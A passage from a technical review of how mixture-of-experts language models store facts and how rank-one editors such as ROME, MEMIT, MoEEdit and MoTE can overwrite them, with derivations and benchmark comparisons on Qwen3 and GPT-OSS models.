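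The method gave each promoted expert about 96% of the gate weight, whereas the router's first choice normally gets about 42%. With the weight set to 42%, religious words were still 3.45 times as probable as without steering, but the effect disappeared at an equal share of 12.5%. Steering towards concepts also barely changed the model's text. A path that makes religious words more likely in general is also very different from one that retrieves a particular fact.

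### What load balancing does to facts

Developers often add a loss to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. In a common version, the loss for a layer with $N$ experts is

$$\mathcal{L} = N \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n\,p_n$$

where $f_n$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $n$ and $p_n$ is the average probability that the router gives it. If each token uses one expert, the loss is 1 when the load is perfectly even and approaches $N$ when every token goes to the same expert.

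Suppose 30% of the tokens concern geography and a layer has eight experts. An even load gives each expert 12.5% of the tokens, so at least three experts have to share geography. If the router divides the geography tokens by country, each fact can be stored in a single expert. If it divides them by wording, tokens about the same fact go to several experts, and each may need its own copy. The load-balancing loss is equally low in both cases.

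Whether training spreads facts across experts depends heavily on how many texts the developers balance at once. If a batch contains only geography, an even load forces every expert to process geography. Wang and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which models balanced over small batches lost their specialisation. They explain this using a simplified loss and small router scores. If all hidden states in a batch share a component, a router that balances the load well must give that component the same score for every expert, so the component no longer affects which experts the router chooses. In the geography batch, the shared component might encode that the text is about geography.

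Evidence from two trained models suggests that a balancing loss may lead the router to suppress the direction that hidden states share. In GPT-OSS-20B, trained with such a loss, hidden states became more alike with depth, but the router's outputs did not become more alike after layer 11 because the router suppressed the shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without such a loss, showed no suppression. But its developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

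Balanced use of experts isn't itself evidence that training has divided the facts among them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that a randomly initialised router already spreads tokens across experts if the tokens' hidden states are diverse. Balancing losses also don't prevent the router from favouring a few experts on particular kinds of text. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested three models on questions from many academic subjects and found a small group of routed experts that received most of the gate weight in every subject.

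This group appeared even in models with shared experts, which should handle the work that all tokens need. Shared experts may affect concepts differently. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts, routed each of six concepts along its own path, while Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have them, sent several concepts down one path. Steering towards religion still worked on Qwen1.5-MoE but failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared experts and fine-grained routing keep any single expert from concentrating a concept. But the two models with separate paths also activate more routed experts per token: eight, compared with four in Qwen1.5-MoE and six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers link the separate paths to this number, but only as a correlation, because the four models differ in many other ways.

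Training may also gather facts in a few experts. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) note that balancing losses can reduce specialisation, but also find a geometric coupling between a router's weights and those of the experts it selects. If an expert adapts to the tokens it receives and the router then sends it more of the same kind, related facts could gather in that expert despite the balancing loss.

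### More experts and more facts

Adding experts increases how much a model can memorise. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small models on invented phone books and measured the largest book each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. This size depended on the model's total number of parameters, even when only some of them ran for each token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

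The same pattern held in larger models trained on about 65 billion tokens of web and encyclopedia text. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on tests of world knowledge such as TriviaQA, but did worse on mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why. Suppose a model must memorise arbitrary labels for $n$ random inputs of dimension $m$, and a router divides the inputs evenly among $K$ experts. Each expert then has to memorise only $n/K$ labels. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the model needs $n/K + Km$ active parameters, while a dense model needs $n$. With a million inputs, a dimension of 100 and 100 experts, this is 20,000 active parameters instead of a million.

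These results are strong evidence against every expert storing its own copy of the phone book. If each did, adding experts wouldn't let the model learn a longer one. The results don't show that each number is stored in a single expert, because a code spread over several experts could have the same capacity. The phone book also has only one entry format, so the model doesn't need separate copies for different wordings.

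*Deconstructing Pre-training* follows OLMoE and the dense OLMo-7B through training and finds signs of both gathering and spreading. The researchers measured how much each hidden unit's direct-effect score rose between checkpoints. The top 1% of units received 49% of the total increase in OLMoE, compared with 26% in OLMo-7B. But masking the most important 1% of feed-forward units lowered HIT@10 on relational facts by about 35% in OLMoE, compared with 96% in OLMo-7B. The researchers conclude that sparse models store knowledge in a more distributed way.

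Part of this difference may come from routing. Each unit in OLMo-7B runs for every token, but a unit in OLMoE runs only when the router chooses its expert, so the same mask can remove less computation from a given prompt. OLMoE also trained on twice as many tokens from a different mixture of texts, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference in data is a possible confound.

### Which disagreements are real

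Some of the disagreement over whether facts are dispersed arises because studies measure different quantities. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the experts for one question lie in many layers, while Jelassi and colleagues found that experts add capacity. These findings are compatible because a fact can depend on many layers without the model storing it many times. Hochman and colleagues found that dense models also use several layers for one fact, so the division into experts may not be the cause of this spread across layers.

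Qwen3 and Mixtral measurably differ within a layer, but neither theory predicts this difference. The theorem allows only one active expert, and the geometric account is about which experts run, not how much each contributes.

Studies conflict more directly over whether single experts have coherent roles. Ye and colleagues describe them as handling unrelated concepts, whereas *The Expert Strikes Back* calls them specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Its researchers tested how well a single hidden unit could detect each of 58 linguistic, coding and text concepts. Units in experts did better than units in dense models, and the gap was larger in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. The comparison gives experts an advantage, because the researchers kept the best result from OLMoE's 1,024 experts but from only 32 layers in OLMo-7B.

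The two studies also select tokens differently. Ye and colleagues count every token for which an expert ranks first, while *The Expert Strikes Back* bases its descriptions on the texts where an expert's output matters most. An expert could receive many unrelated tokens but contribute strongly to only one kind. Applying both methods to the same experts would show how much of the conflict remains.

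It is also unclear whether ordinary training sorts facts by relation. Nandakumar and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' experiments as evidence that it does, but several of the highest-scoring experts in those experiments were used for capitals, languages and birthplaces, which looks more like sorting by broad subject. There is even less evidence on whether training stores copies of a fact in different experts, because none of these studies removes the experts needed for one wording of a fact and then tests another wording.

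## What happens to a rank-one edit when the memory is divided among experts?

An editor can overwrite a fact without knowing how training spread it over the experts. In rank-one editing, the editor finds the vector that one layer would have to produce at one token for the model to output the new object, then changes the weights so that the layer produces it. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the editor also has to divide this change among several experts' matrices.

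### The edit in a dense layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), Meng and colleagues' method for dense models, uses a key for the subject, a target value for the new fact, and a summary of the keys that ordinary text produces.

The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters the layer's last matrix $W$ at the subject's last token. It varies with the text before the subject, so ROME averages it over 20 short random openings. Without these openings, ROME's overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

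The target value $v_*$ is found by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the layer's output at that token by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to make the new object more probable. The edit is meant to change who owns Bing Videos without changing what kind of thing it is, so a penalty keeps the model's continuations of a phrase such as "Bing Videos is a" close to the original ones.

What remains is to change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit between them, which means that

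$$W C = V K^{\top}, \quad \text{with } C = K K^{\top}$$

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but must satisfy $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ exactly. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W} C = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, and then choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint, gives the edit:

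$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

- $v_* - W k_*$ is the edit residual, the target output minus the layer's present output.
- $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys (strictly, an uncentred one, because nobody subtracts the mean).
- $C^{-1}k_*$ is the subject's key, turned away from the directions in which ordinary keys are large.
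- The denominator sets the scale, so that the key $k_*$ receives the whole residual and no more.

Any other key $k$ receives a fraction of the residual equal to $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k \,/\, k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. Suppose keys have two entries, $k_*$ is (1, 1), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1 because ordinary keys mostly point along the first axis. An ordinary key of (1, 0) then receives 10% of the residual, whereas it would receive 50% if the editor ignored $C$. The covariance reduces the edit's effect on common inputs but increases it on rare ones, since a key of (0, 1) receives 90%.

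Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys, which they collect by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They include keys from all tokens, not only those in the names of subjects.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) attributes the difference between the two methods to their objectives: ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, while MEMIT minimises the sum of the errors on new and old facts. For a single fact at a single layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$ and $C_0$ is a scaled version of $C$. One layer therefore supplies only part of the residual. MEMIT edits several layers in order, layers 3 to 8 in the dense model GPT-J, and at each one divides the remaining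 residual equally among the layers still to be edited.

### Editing a single expert

The search for a target value works the same way in a mixture-of-experts layer as in a dense one, because it treats the layer's output as one vector. Gu and colleagues describe it the same way for both. The edit residual is $r = v_* - \sum_n g_n W_n k_n$.

If the editor changes only expert $n$, by a matrix $\Delta_n$, the layer's output moves by $g_n \Delta_n k_n$. This has to equal $r$, so the expert's own output has to move by $r/g_n$. The rank-one formula becomes

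$$\Delta_n = \frac{r}{g_n} \cdot \frac{(C_n^{-1}k_n)^{\top}}{k_n^{\top} C_n^{-1} k_n}$$

where $C_n$ is the covariance of the keys that this expert computes.

An expert with a gate weight of 0.1 must change its output by ten times the residual, which makes the edit sensitive to the gate weight on other prompts. If rewording the prompt leaves the expert's key unchanged but raises its gate weight from 0.1 to 0.3, the layer's output moves by three times the residual and overshoots the target.

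The expert with the highest gate weight needs the smallest change, provided that the experts' keys have similar lengths. It may not be the expert that the old answer depended on. The formula uses the old weights only to compute $r$, so an editor can write the new fact into an expert that contributed nothing to the old answer.

### Editing all the active experts together

Gu and colleagues instead choose the changes to all experts jointly. Their objective adds three terms:

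$$\min_{\{\Delta_n\}} \; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} \Big\| \sum_{n} g_{i,n}(W_n + \Delta_n)k_{i,n} - v_i \Big\|^2 + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \Big\| \sum_{n} g_{i,n}\Delta_n k_{i,n} \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{n} \|\Delta_n\|^2$$

- $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of facts to edit, and $v_i$ is the target output for fact $i$.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of prompts on which the layer's output should stay the same.
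- $g_{i,n}$ and $k_{i,n}$ are expert $n$'s gate weight and key on prompt $i$.
- $\lambda$ sets the price of large weight changes.

To see how this divides an edit, take one fact and leave out the preservation term. The objective shrinks to

$$\Big\| \sum_n g_n \Delta_n k_n - r \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n \|\Delta_n\|^2$$

Let $e = r - \sum_n g_n \Delta_n k_n$ be the part of the residual that the edit leaves uncorrected. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta_n$ to zero gives $\lambda \Delta_n = g_n\, e\, k_n^{\top}$. Every expert's change therefore shifts its output along the same direction, $e$, and the changes differ only in size and in the key they respond to.

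Substituting these changes back into the definition of $e$ gives $e = r - e\,s/\lambda$, where $s = \sum_m g_m^2 \|k_m\|^2$. So $e = \lambda r/(s + \lambda)$, and

$$\Delta_n = \frac{r\, g_n k_n^{\top}}{\sum_m g_m^2 \|k_m\|^2 + \lambda}$$

The same formula follows from the batch solution that Maksimov and colleagues give, when the batch contains a single edit. They place the experts' keys end to end, each multiplied by its gate weight, to form one long vector:

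$$\psi = [\,g_1k_1;\; g_2k_2;\; \dots;\; g_Nk_N\,]$$

They also place the experts' last matrices side by side, so the layer's output is one wide matrix times $\psi$. This is the same form as in a dense layer, except that most of $\psi$ is zero because most experts are idle. The joint edit is therefore a dense edit with a mostly zero key. The plain norm penalty treats all directions alike, as if the covariance of ordinary keys were the identity matrix.

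Expert $n$ contributes a share $g_n^2\|k_n\|^2/s$ of the change in the layer's output. The gate weight $g_n$ is squared because it scales both the expert's weight change and the effect of that change on the output.

### Two illustrations

Suppose the router picks two experts with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, both keys have length one, and $\lambda$ is zero. Then $s$ is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the experts carry 69% and 31% of the change. The table shows how much of the residual survives under a hypothetical rewording that leaves the remaining experts' keys unchanged.

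| Routing on the rewording | Joint edit | Edit to expert 1 only | Edit to expert 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experts, same gate weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert 2 replaced, expert 1 still at 0.6 | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert 1 replaced, expert 2 still at 0.4 | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Same experts, gate weights swapped | 92% | 67% | 150% |

The joint edit never fails completely in these cases, but it loses part of its effect whenever the router replaces either expert. Whether 69% is enough to change the answer depends on which fact is being edited, because later layers don't respond proportionally to the layer's output.

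In the second illustration, eight experts have equal gate weights of 1/8, again with keys of length one and no penalty. The joint edit changes each expert's matrix by the norm of the residual, so the combined norm of the eight changes is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times that of the residual. An edit to one expert must have a norm 8 times that of the residual, or about 2.8 times that of the whole joint edit.

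Smaller changes to each expert should disturb unrelated text less, but editing several experts together affects more of that text. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, a single edited expert would run for about 6% of tokens, while at least one of eight edited experts would run for about 41%.

Real gate weights are uneven. Suppose the largest of the eight is 23%, the average that *SAE Interprets MoE* gives for one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the other seven shared the rest equally and all keys had the same length, the leading expert would account for 38% of a joint edit and each of the others for about 9%, so losing one of those seven would weaken the edit only slightly.

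A positive $\lambda$ reduces the edit, and the reduction grows as the router divides its weight more evenly. The layer's output changes by a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the residual. With $\lambda$ at 1, the value that Gu and colleagues use, this fraction is 34% for the pair of experts and 11% for the eight. Keys in a trained model don't have length one, so these percentages don't predict the results of Gu and colleagues' experiments.

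### One covariance for each expert

The plain penalty ignores which inputs are common, and common inputs are what $C$ protects in the dense edit. Restoring that protection requires a covariance for every expert, because each expert computes its own keys. If the editor ignores interactions between experts, the joint edit without a norm penalty becomes

$$\Delta_n = \frac{r\, g_n (C_n^{-1}k_n)^{\top}}{\sum_m g_m^2\, k_m^{\top} C_m^{-1} k_m}$$

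The covariance $C_n$ sums over the ordinary tokens that reach expert $n$, each weighted by the square of its gate weight. An expert that receives a tenth as many tokens as another, with similar keys and gate weights, has a covariance a tenth as large and carries ten times as much of the edit. This limits the damage to ordinary text, but it also puts the new fact mainly in a rarely used expert, which the router may not select when the prompt is reworded.

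Covariance is also hardest to estimate for rarely used experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, keys have 768 entries and the average expert processes 6,250 of 100,000 tokens. An expert with a tenth of the average load processes only 625, so its estimated covariance has at least 143 directions with no data, and the editor can't invert it. In GPT-OSS-20B, keys have 2,880 entries and the average expert processes 12,500 of the 100,000 tokens, so an expert has this problem if its load is below about 23% of the average.

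Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible but doesn't supply the missing information. The inverse is largest in the directions with the least data, so the edit is weighted toward directions that look unused only because the sample was small.

An editor could avoid the shortage by passing every token through every expert, whatever the router chooses. Gu and colleagues' definition, read literally, does this, since it collects a key from each expert for every preservation prompt. But the edit then protects each expert's responses to tokens that expert never receives in normal use, which leaves less room for new facts. Gu and colleagues give a sample size of 100,000 but don't say how many of the samples the router had sent to each expert.

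Separate covariances also miss interactions between experts. When an ordinary token uses two edited experts, their changes might add up or cancel. Gu and colleagues' preservation term captures this because it measures the combined change. A covariance captures it only if it includes the products of every expert's key entries with every other expert's.

### Experts that did not run

An expert whose gate weight $g_n$ is zero on the edited prompt receives no update, because $g_n$ multiplies the whole formula. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a joint edit of one prompt at one token therefore changes at most 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. If a reworded prompt is routed to eight other experts, the edit has no effect in that layer.

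How often this could happen depends on which token the edit targets. ROME edits the layer at the subject's last token, and in these models a token can't receive information from later ones. "Bing Videos is from" and "Bing Videos belongs to" must therefore produce the same routing at the end of "Videos" in every layer. Only a change in the text before the end of the subject, such as the stray "J." in CounterFact, can alter the routing there. An edit at the prompt's final token would be much more vulnerable to rewording, because all of the wording precedes it.

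In a dense model, ROME accounts for variation in the preceding text by averaging the keys from random openings. In a mixture-of-experts layer, different openings may also activate different experts, and an average key doesn't make sense for an expert that ran in only some of them. The joint objective can instead treat each opening as a separate example, with its own keys and gate weights, so that every expert active in any of them receives part of the edit. The edit then changes more experts, so more unrelated text passes through the edited ones.

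A shared expert would avoid the problem, and an editor could apply the dense formula to it with a covariance computed from all the text. Maksimov and colleagues edited Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has shared experts, but don't report editing only those experts.

### The size of the joint system

The length of the long key $\psi$ is the number of experts times the width of each, which comes to 98,304 for a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 92,160 for one of GPT-OSS-20B. A full covariance for the Qwen3 layer would have 9.7 billion entries and take about 39 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so inverting this one would take about two million times as much as inverting the covariance of a single expert.

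Gu and colleagues estimate even more computation because they count one such system for each entry of the output vector. Their derivation shows that all these systems contain the same matrix, so one factorisation would be enough. Even that would be far too slow for routine editing.

With only the plain norm penalty, the problem largely disappears. A single edit requires one division, and Maksimov and colleagues show that a batch of $T$ edits requires inverting a $T \times T$ matrix. The large system becomes necessary when the editor must also protect ordinary inputs across all experts at once. Editors designed for mixture-of-experts models protect these inputs with less computation, and some update one expert at a time.

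### Why the edited layer's own routing stays the same

A layer's router receives the vector $u$ before any expert runs, so changing the experts' last matrices can't alter $u$, the router's scores, the gate weights or the keys for that token in that layer. It also can't alter the same layer's routing of later tokens in the prompt, because those tokens receive information about earlier ones only from the layers below. The edit can change routing only in later layers, or once the model generates different text.

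For an edit to one layer without a penalty, the algebra therefore holds exactly on the edited prompt if the editor uses that prompt's own keys and gate weights. The same experts run with the same gate weights, and the layer returns $v_*$. The search for $v_*$ also accounts for later routing on that prompt, because each step runs the rest of the model with the trial output in place. It does not account for how the edit might change later routing on other prompts.

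Spreading an edit over several layers weakens the guarantee, because a change in layer 3 alters the input to the routers in layers 4 to 7. MEMIT already recomputes the keys after editing each layer. An adapted version would also have to recompute the active experts and their gate weights before editing the next one.

### No direct test of ROME or MEMIT

No published test of unmodified ROME or MEMIT on a mixture-of-experts model has turned up. Gu and colleagues compare their editor with three forms of fine-tuning and with UnKE, an editor for unstructured text. *EngramEdit* (2026) leaves out AlphaEdit, a dense method that extends MEMIT's approach, because applying its rule to routed experts would require choosing the experts and dividing the update among them, and there is no single correct way to do this.

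Maksimov and colleagues come closest. One of their comparisons solves the joint objective directly and spreads the result over several layers on a schedule like MEMIT's. The table shows the scores after 1,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Edit specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 |

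The edits usually work on the original prompt and do little harm elsewhere, but they often fail on rewordings. Maksimov and colleagues attribute the weak results to the method treating the experts as unrelated blocks. A simpler explanation may be that, to save time, they compute the solution only at the last edited layer and reuse it in the earlier ones, whereas MEMIT computes a new solution for each layer. (Their text and the table's caption differ on whether they scale the residuals or the finished updates.) Expert 12 in layer 7 shares only its number with expert 12 in layer 3, so a change designed for the keys of one is close to arbitrary for the other. The last layer still receives its full correction, which may be why efficacy stayed fairly high.

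A future test of ROME on a mixture-of-experts model would also need a dense baseline with the same number of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 ZsRE edits one after another on GPT-J, a dense model, which left efficacy at 21.0 and edit specificity at 0.9, compared with 96.7 and 26.6 for MEMIT. If ROME did badly after many edits to a mixture-of-experts model, routing would be a plausible cause only if a comparable dense model had done well after the same edits.

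## How do editors built for mixture-of-experts models work, and how well?

Two published methods rewrite a mixture-of-experts model's existing experts. Gu and colleagues presented MoEEdit at ICLR in 2026. Maksimov and colleagues followed in May with MoE Tucker Editor (MoTE), which is about six times as fast by their measure but usually a little less accurate. Both start from the joint objective, which spreads the edit for one fact over all the experts active on the prompt. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, either method makes the new object more probable than the old one on at least 97% of the edited prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, they do about as well on the edited prompts but fail on more than half of the rewordings of those prompts.

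### A projector for each expert

MoEEdit first finds which changes to an expert's last matrix would leave ordinary outputs unchanged. Gu and colleagues use 100,000 samples to collect the keys that each expert computes, and place the keys of expert $n$ in the columns of a matrix $K_n$. They then find the eigenvectors of $K_n K_n^{\top}$. Ordinary keys have large components along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and almost none along those with eigenvalues near zero.

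They keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02. If these form the columns of $U_n$, the projector is

$$P_n = U_n U_n^{\top}$$

and every change to expert $n$ has to take the form $\Delta_n = \hat{\Delta}_n P_n$. For a preserved key $k$, $P_n k$ is close to zero, so $\Delta_n k$ is too, whatever $\hat{\Delta}_n$ turns out to be. This is null-space projection, which Gu and colleagues adapted from the dense editor AlphaEdit.

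ROME's covariance shrinks the update along common directions, whereas the projector removes it entirely. In the earlier example with the key (1, 1), an ordinary key (1, 0) received 10% of the residual. If the projector removes the first axis, that key receives none of the residual, and a key (0, 1) receives all of it.

The projection makes a subject hard to edit if its key lies mostly in forbidden directions. A key of (1, 0.1) shrinks to (0, 0.1) after projection, so the weights have to change by ten times the residual to deliver it in full. With a gate weight of one and the penalty $\lambda$ set to 1, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments, the update would deliver only 1% of the residual.

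The protection is also only approximate. If the 100,000 keys span all 768 dimensions of a Qwen3 expert, no direction is unused, and the threshold picks out the least used ones. The shortage of samples for rarely used experts also weakens the protection, because the projector lets the edit use every direction that looks unused in the samples. But the protection applies to each expert separately, so it doesn't depend on the gate weights that the router gives to a preserved key.

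### Solving for one expert at a time

With the projectors in place, MoEEdit handles facts in batches of 50. For each batch:

1. Find a target output for every fact by gradient descent, with 25 steps on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 50 on GPT-OSS-20B.
2. Record the gate weights and keys of the experts that run on each prompt, and project the keys.
3. Take one expert at random, hold the changes to all the others fixed, and solve for its own change.
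4. Continue until every active expert has had a turn, which makes one pass, and then repeat.
5. Write the changes into the weights and move to the next layer, collecting the keys and gate weights afresh.

Step 3 is an ordinary regularised least-squares problem, with the solution

$$\hat{\Delta}_n = \Big(\sum_i g_{i,n}\, r_{i,n}\, \tilde{k}_{i,n}^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_{i,n}^2\, \tilde{k}_{i,n}\tilde{k}_{i,n}^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

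- $\tilde{k}_{i,n} = P_n k_{i,n}$ is expert $n$'s projected key on fact $i$.
- $g_{i,n}$ is its gate weight on that fact.
- $r_{i,n}$ is what remains of the edit residual after the other experts' changes.

(Gu and colleagues' printed definition of $r_{i,n}$ doesn't subtract the output that expert $n$ already produces. This must be a slip, because the edit would then add that output a second time.)

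The matrix to invert has 768 rows for a Qwen3 expert, compared with 98,304 for the whole layer. Gu and colleagues write that the cost grows linearly with the width of an expert, but by their own count of operations, the cost of the inversion grows with the cube of that width. Skipping inactive experts would save little if the router chose experts at random, because 50 facts with eight experts each would activate about 96% of the 128.

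Repeated passes affect how the solver divides an edit among experts, as well as how complete the edit is. Suppose two experts have gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their projected keys have length 10, $\lambda$ is 1, and the solver always starts with expert 1. After one pass, the pair delivers over 99% of the residual, but expert 1 supplies 97%, so almost all of the edit would be lost if a rewording made the router drop that expert. The joint optimum would give expert 1 a share of 68%. Its share is still 90% after four passes and 81% after ten.

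Real batches are more complicated because 50 facts compete for the same experts. When Gu and colleagues varied the number of passes from 2 to 20, efficacy and generalization rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They recommend 6 to 10 passes, but their main experiments used four on Qwen3, editing layers 3 to 7, and ten on GPT-OSS, editing only layer 5.

### Shrinking the matrix to the number of edits

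Gu and colleagues solve for one expert at a time because they think solving for all of them together takes too much computation. In a synthetic test, their direct solver became infeasible beyond about 60 experts. Maksimov and colleagues use algebra to avoid this problem.

Let the columns of $\Psi$ be the long keys $\psi$ of the facts in a batch, and let the columns of $R$ be their edit residuals. The joint solution is

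$$\Delta = R\,\Psi^{\top}(\Psi\Psi^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The matrix in brackets is the large one for the whole layer. But $\Psi^{\top}(\Psi\Psi^{\top} + \lambda I)$ and $(\Psi^{\top}\Psi + \lambda I)\Psi^{\top}$ are the same thing, since both multiply out to $\Psi^{\top}\Psi\Psi^{\top} + \lambda\Psi^{\top}$. Moving each bracket to the other side as an inverse gives

$$\Delta = R\,(\Psi^{\top}\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^{\top}$$

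which is a special case of the Woodbury identity. The matrix to invert now has one row per fact, or 50 for a batch. Its entry for facts $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_n g_{i,n}g_{j,n}\,k_{i,n}\cdot k_{j,n}$, which is zero when the two facts have no active expert in common, so the solver has to reconcile only facts that share experts.

The shortcut works only without a separate preservation term. Null-space projection moves that protection into the keys, so the two ideas work well together.

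### A low-rank form shared by the experts

Maksimov and colleagues argue that experts in one layer have much in common because they trained together, and that an edit should respect this. They stack the experts' last matrices into a three-dimensional array and compute its Tucker decomposition, which describes the array by a few main directions for the outputs, a few for the keys, and a few patterns of variation across experts. MoTE keeps these directions fixed and writes each expert's change as

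$$\Delta_n = U_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_a c_{n,a}\,G_a\Big)U_{\text{in}}^{\top}P_n$$

- $U_{\text{out}}$ and $U_{\text{in}}$ contain the main output and key directions, which all experts in the layer share.
- $c_{n,a}$ is the extent to which expert $n$ follows pattern $a$.
- $G_a$ is a small matrix for pattern $a$, and these small matrices are the only unknowns.
- $P_n$ is the same kind of projector that MoEEdit uses.

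This formula drops any part of the edit residual outside the directions in $U_{\text{out}}$, so the layer can't reach every target. Because all the experts share the same small matrices, the edit also generally changes experts that didn't run on the edited prompt. A plain joint edit leaves those experts untouched, so MoTE could in principle do better on rewordings that are routed to different experts, although its generalization scores show no such advantage.

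MoTE depends on its projector. When Maksimov and colleagues removed it, MoTE scored between 48 and 51 on efficacy, generalization and edit specificity in all three models they tested, about what choosing between the two objects at random would score. Little else restrained the edits, since $\lambda$ was as low as 0.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.01 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Gu and colleagues also removed the projector from MoEEdit, but they report only how this affected routing.

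### What reusing one layer's solution assumes

MoTE solves for the small matrices only at the last edited layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each earlier layer, it reuses these matrices, scaled down, with that layer's own main directions and projectors. Maksimov and colleagues write that these directions correctly translate the change into each layer's space.

This would be true if a given fact had nearly the same coordinates in every edited layer. Those coordinates combine the keys, the gate weights and the patterns across experts, and each layer has its own router. A prompt that reaches experts following pattern 1 in layer 7 may reach experts following pattern 4 in layer 3, where the small matrix meant for pattern 1 would have little effect on it. The directions also need not match across layers, because a decomposition orders them by size rather than meaning and gives each an arbitrary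 sign. A change that pushes towards the new object in layer 7 could therefore push away from it in layer 3.

MoTE's scaling is also odd. With five layers, MEMIT assigns them 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and all of the remaining residual in turn, so each layer gets a fifth of the original. MoTE uses the same fractions but never recomputes the residual. If every layer made its full assigned change, the total would be 2.3 times the intended change. The edits still work reasonably well, which suggests either that the earlier layers contribute much less than intended or that overshooting does little harm to CounterFact scores, since the benchmark tests only whether the new object is more probable than the old one.

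Maksimov and colleagues measured how MoEEdit's solver performs when it solves one layer and reuses the result. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, reuse lowered efficacy from 97.9 to 83.5 and generalization from 86.5 to 69.8. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, generalization fell from 78.6 to 53.8. On GPT-OSS-20B, efficacy fell from 96.9 to 89.5, but generalization rose by two points.

They call these variants naive and present MoTE's better scores as evidence for the shared low-rank form. The comparison supports this only among methods that reuse a solution. With reuse, replacing the direct joint solution with the low-rank form raised generalization on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 69.7 to 82.6 but lowered edit specificity from 83.7 to 79.6. On GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered generalization by three points. Nobody has reported results for MoTE or the direct joint solution with each layer solved separately. Without both results, we can't tell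 whether the low-rank form helps with editing in general or only limits the damage from reuse.

### Scores after 1,000 edits

In the table, "first run" is Gu and colleagues' test of MoEEdit, and "rerun" is Maksimov and colleagues' test of it. Both groups made 1,000 edits in 20 batches of 50. The table shows efficacy, generalization and edit specificity, in that order. The times are for CounterFact.

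| Model | Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 13.3, 15.1, 84.5 | 41.3, 40.5, 40.9 | – |
| | MoEEdit, first run | 99.3, 94.1, 81.0 | 84.5, 78.0, 42.8 | – |
| | MoEEdit, rerun | 97.9, 86.5, 83.5 | 75.3, 67.3, 43.2 | 477 |
| | MoTE | 97.0, 82.6, 79.6 | 72.6, 63.9, 42.7 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 11.8, 14.7, 84.5 | 33.2, 32.1, 28.0 | – |
| | MoEEdit, first run | 95.9, 44.1, 81.1 | 81.7, 68.4, 32.6 | – |
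| | MoEEdit, rerun | 96.9, 38.8, 80.9 | 68.4, 59.2, 33.2 | 469 |
| | MoTE | 94.6, 37.6, 81.9 | 66.4, 60.0, 37.1 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 15.1, 16.4, 85.9 | 44.3, 43.6, 42.9 | – |
| | MoEEdit, rerun | 93.4, 78.6, 78.0 | 61.4, 54.9, 40.9 | 717 |
| | MoTE | 89.2, 68.4, 75.3 | 58.4, 51.8, 39.0 | 113 |

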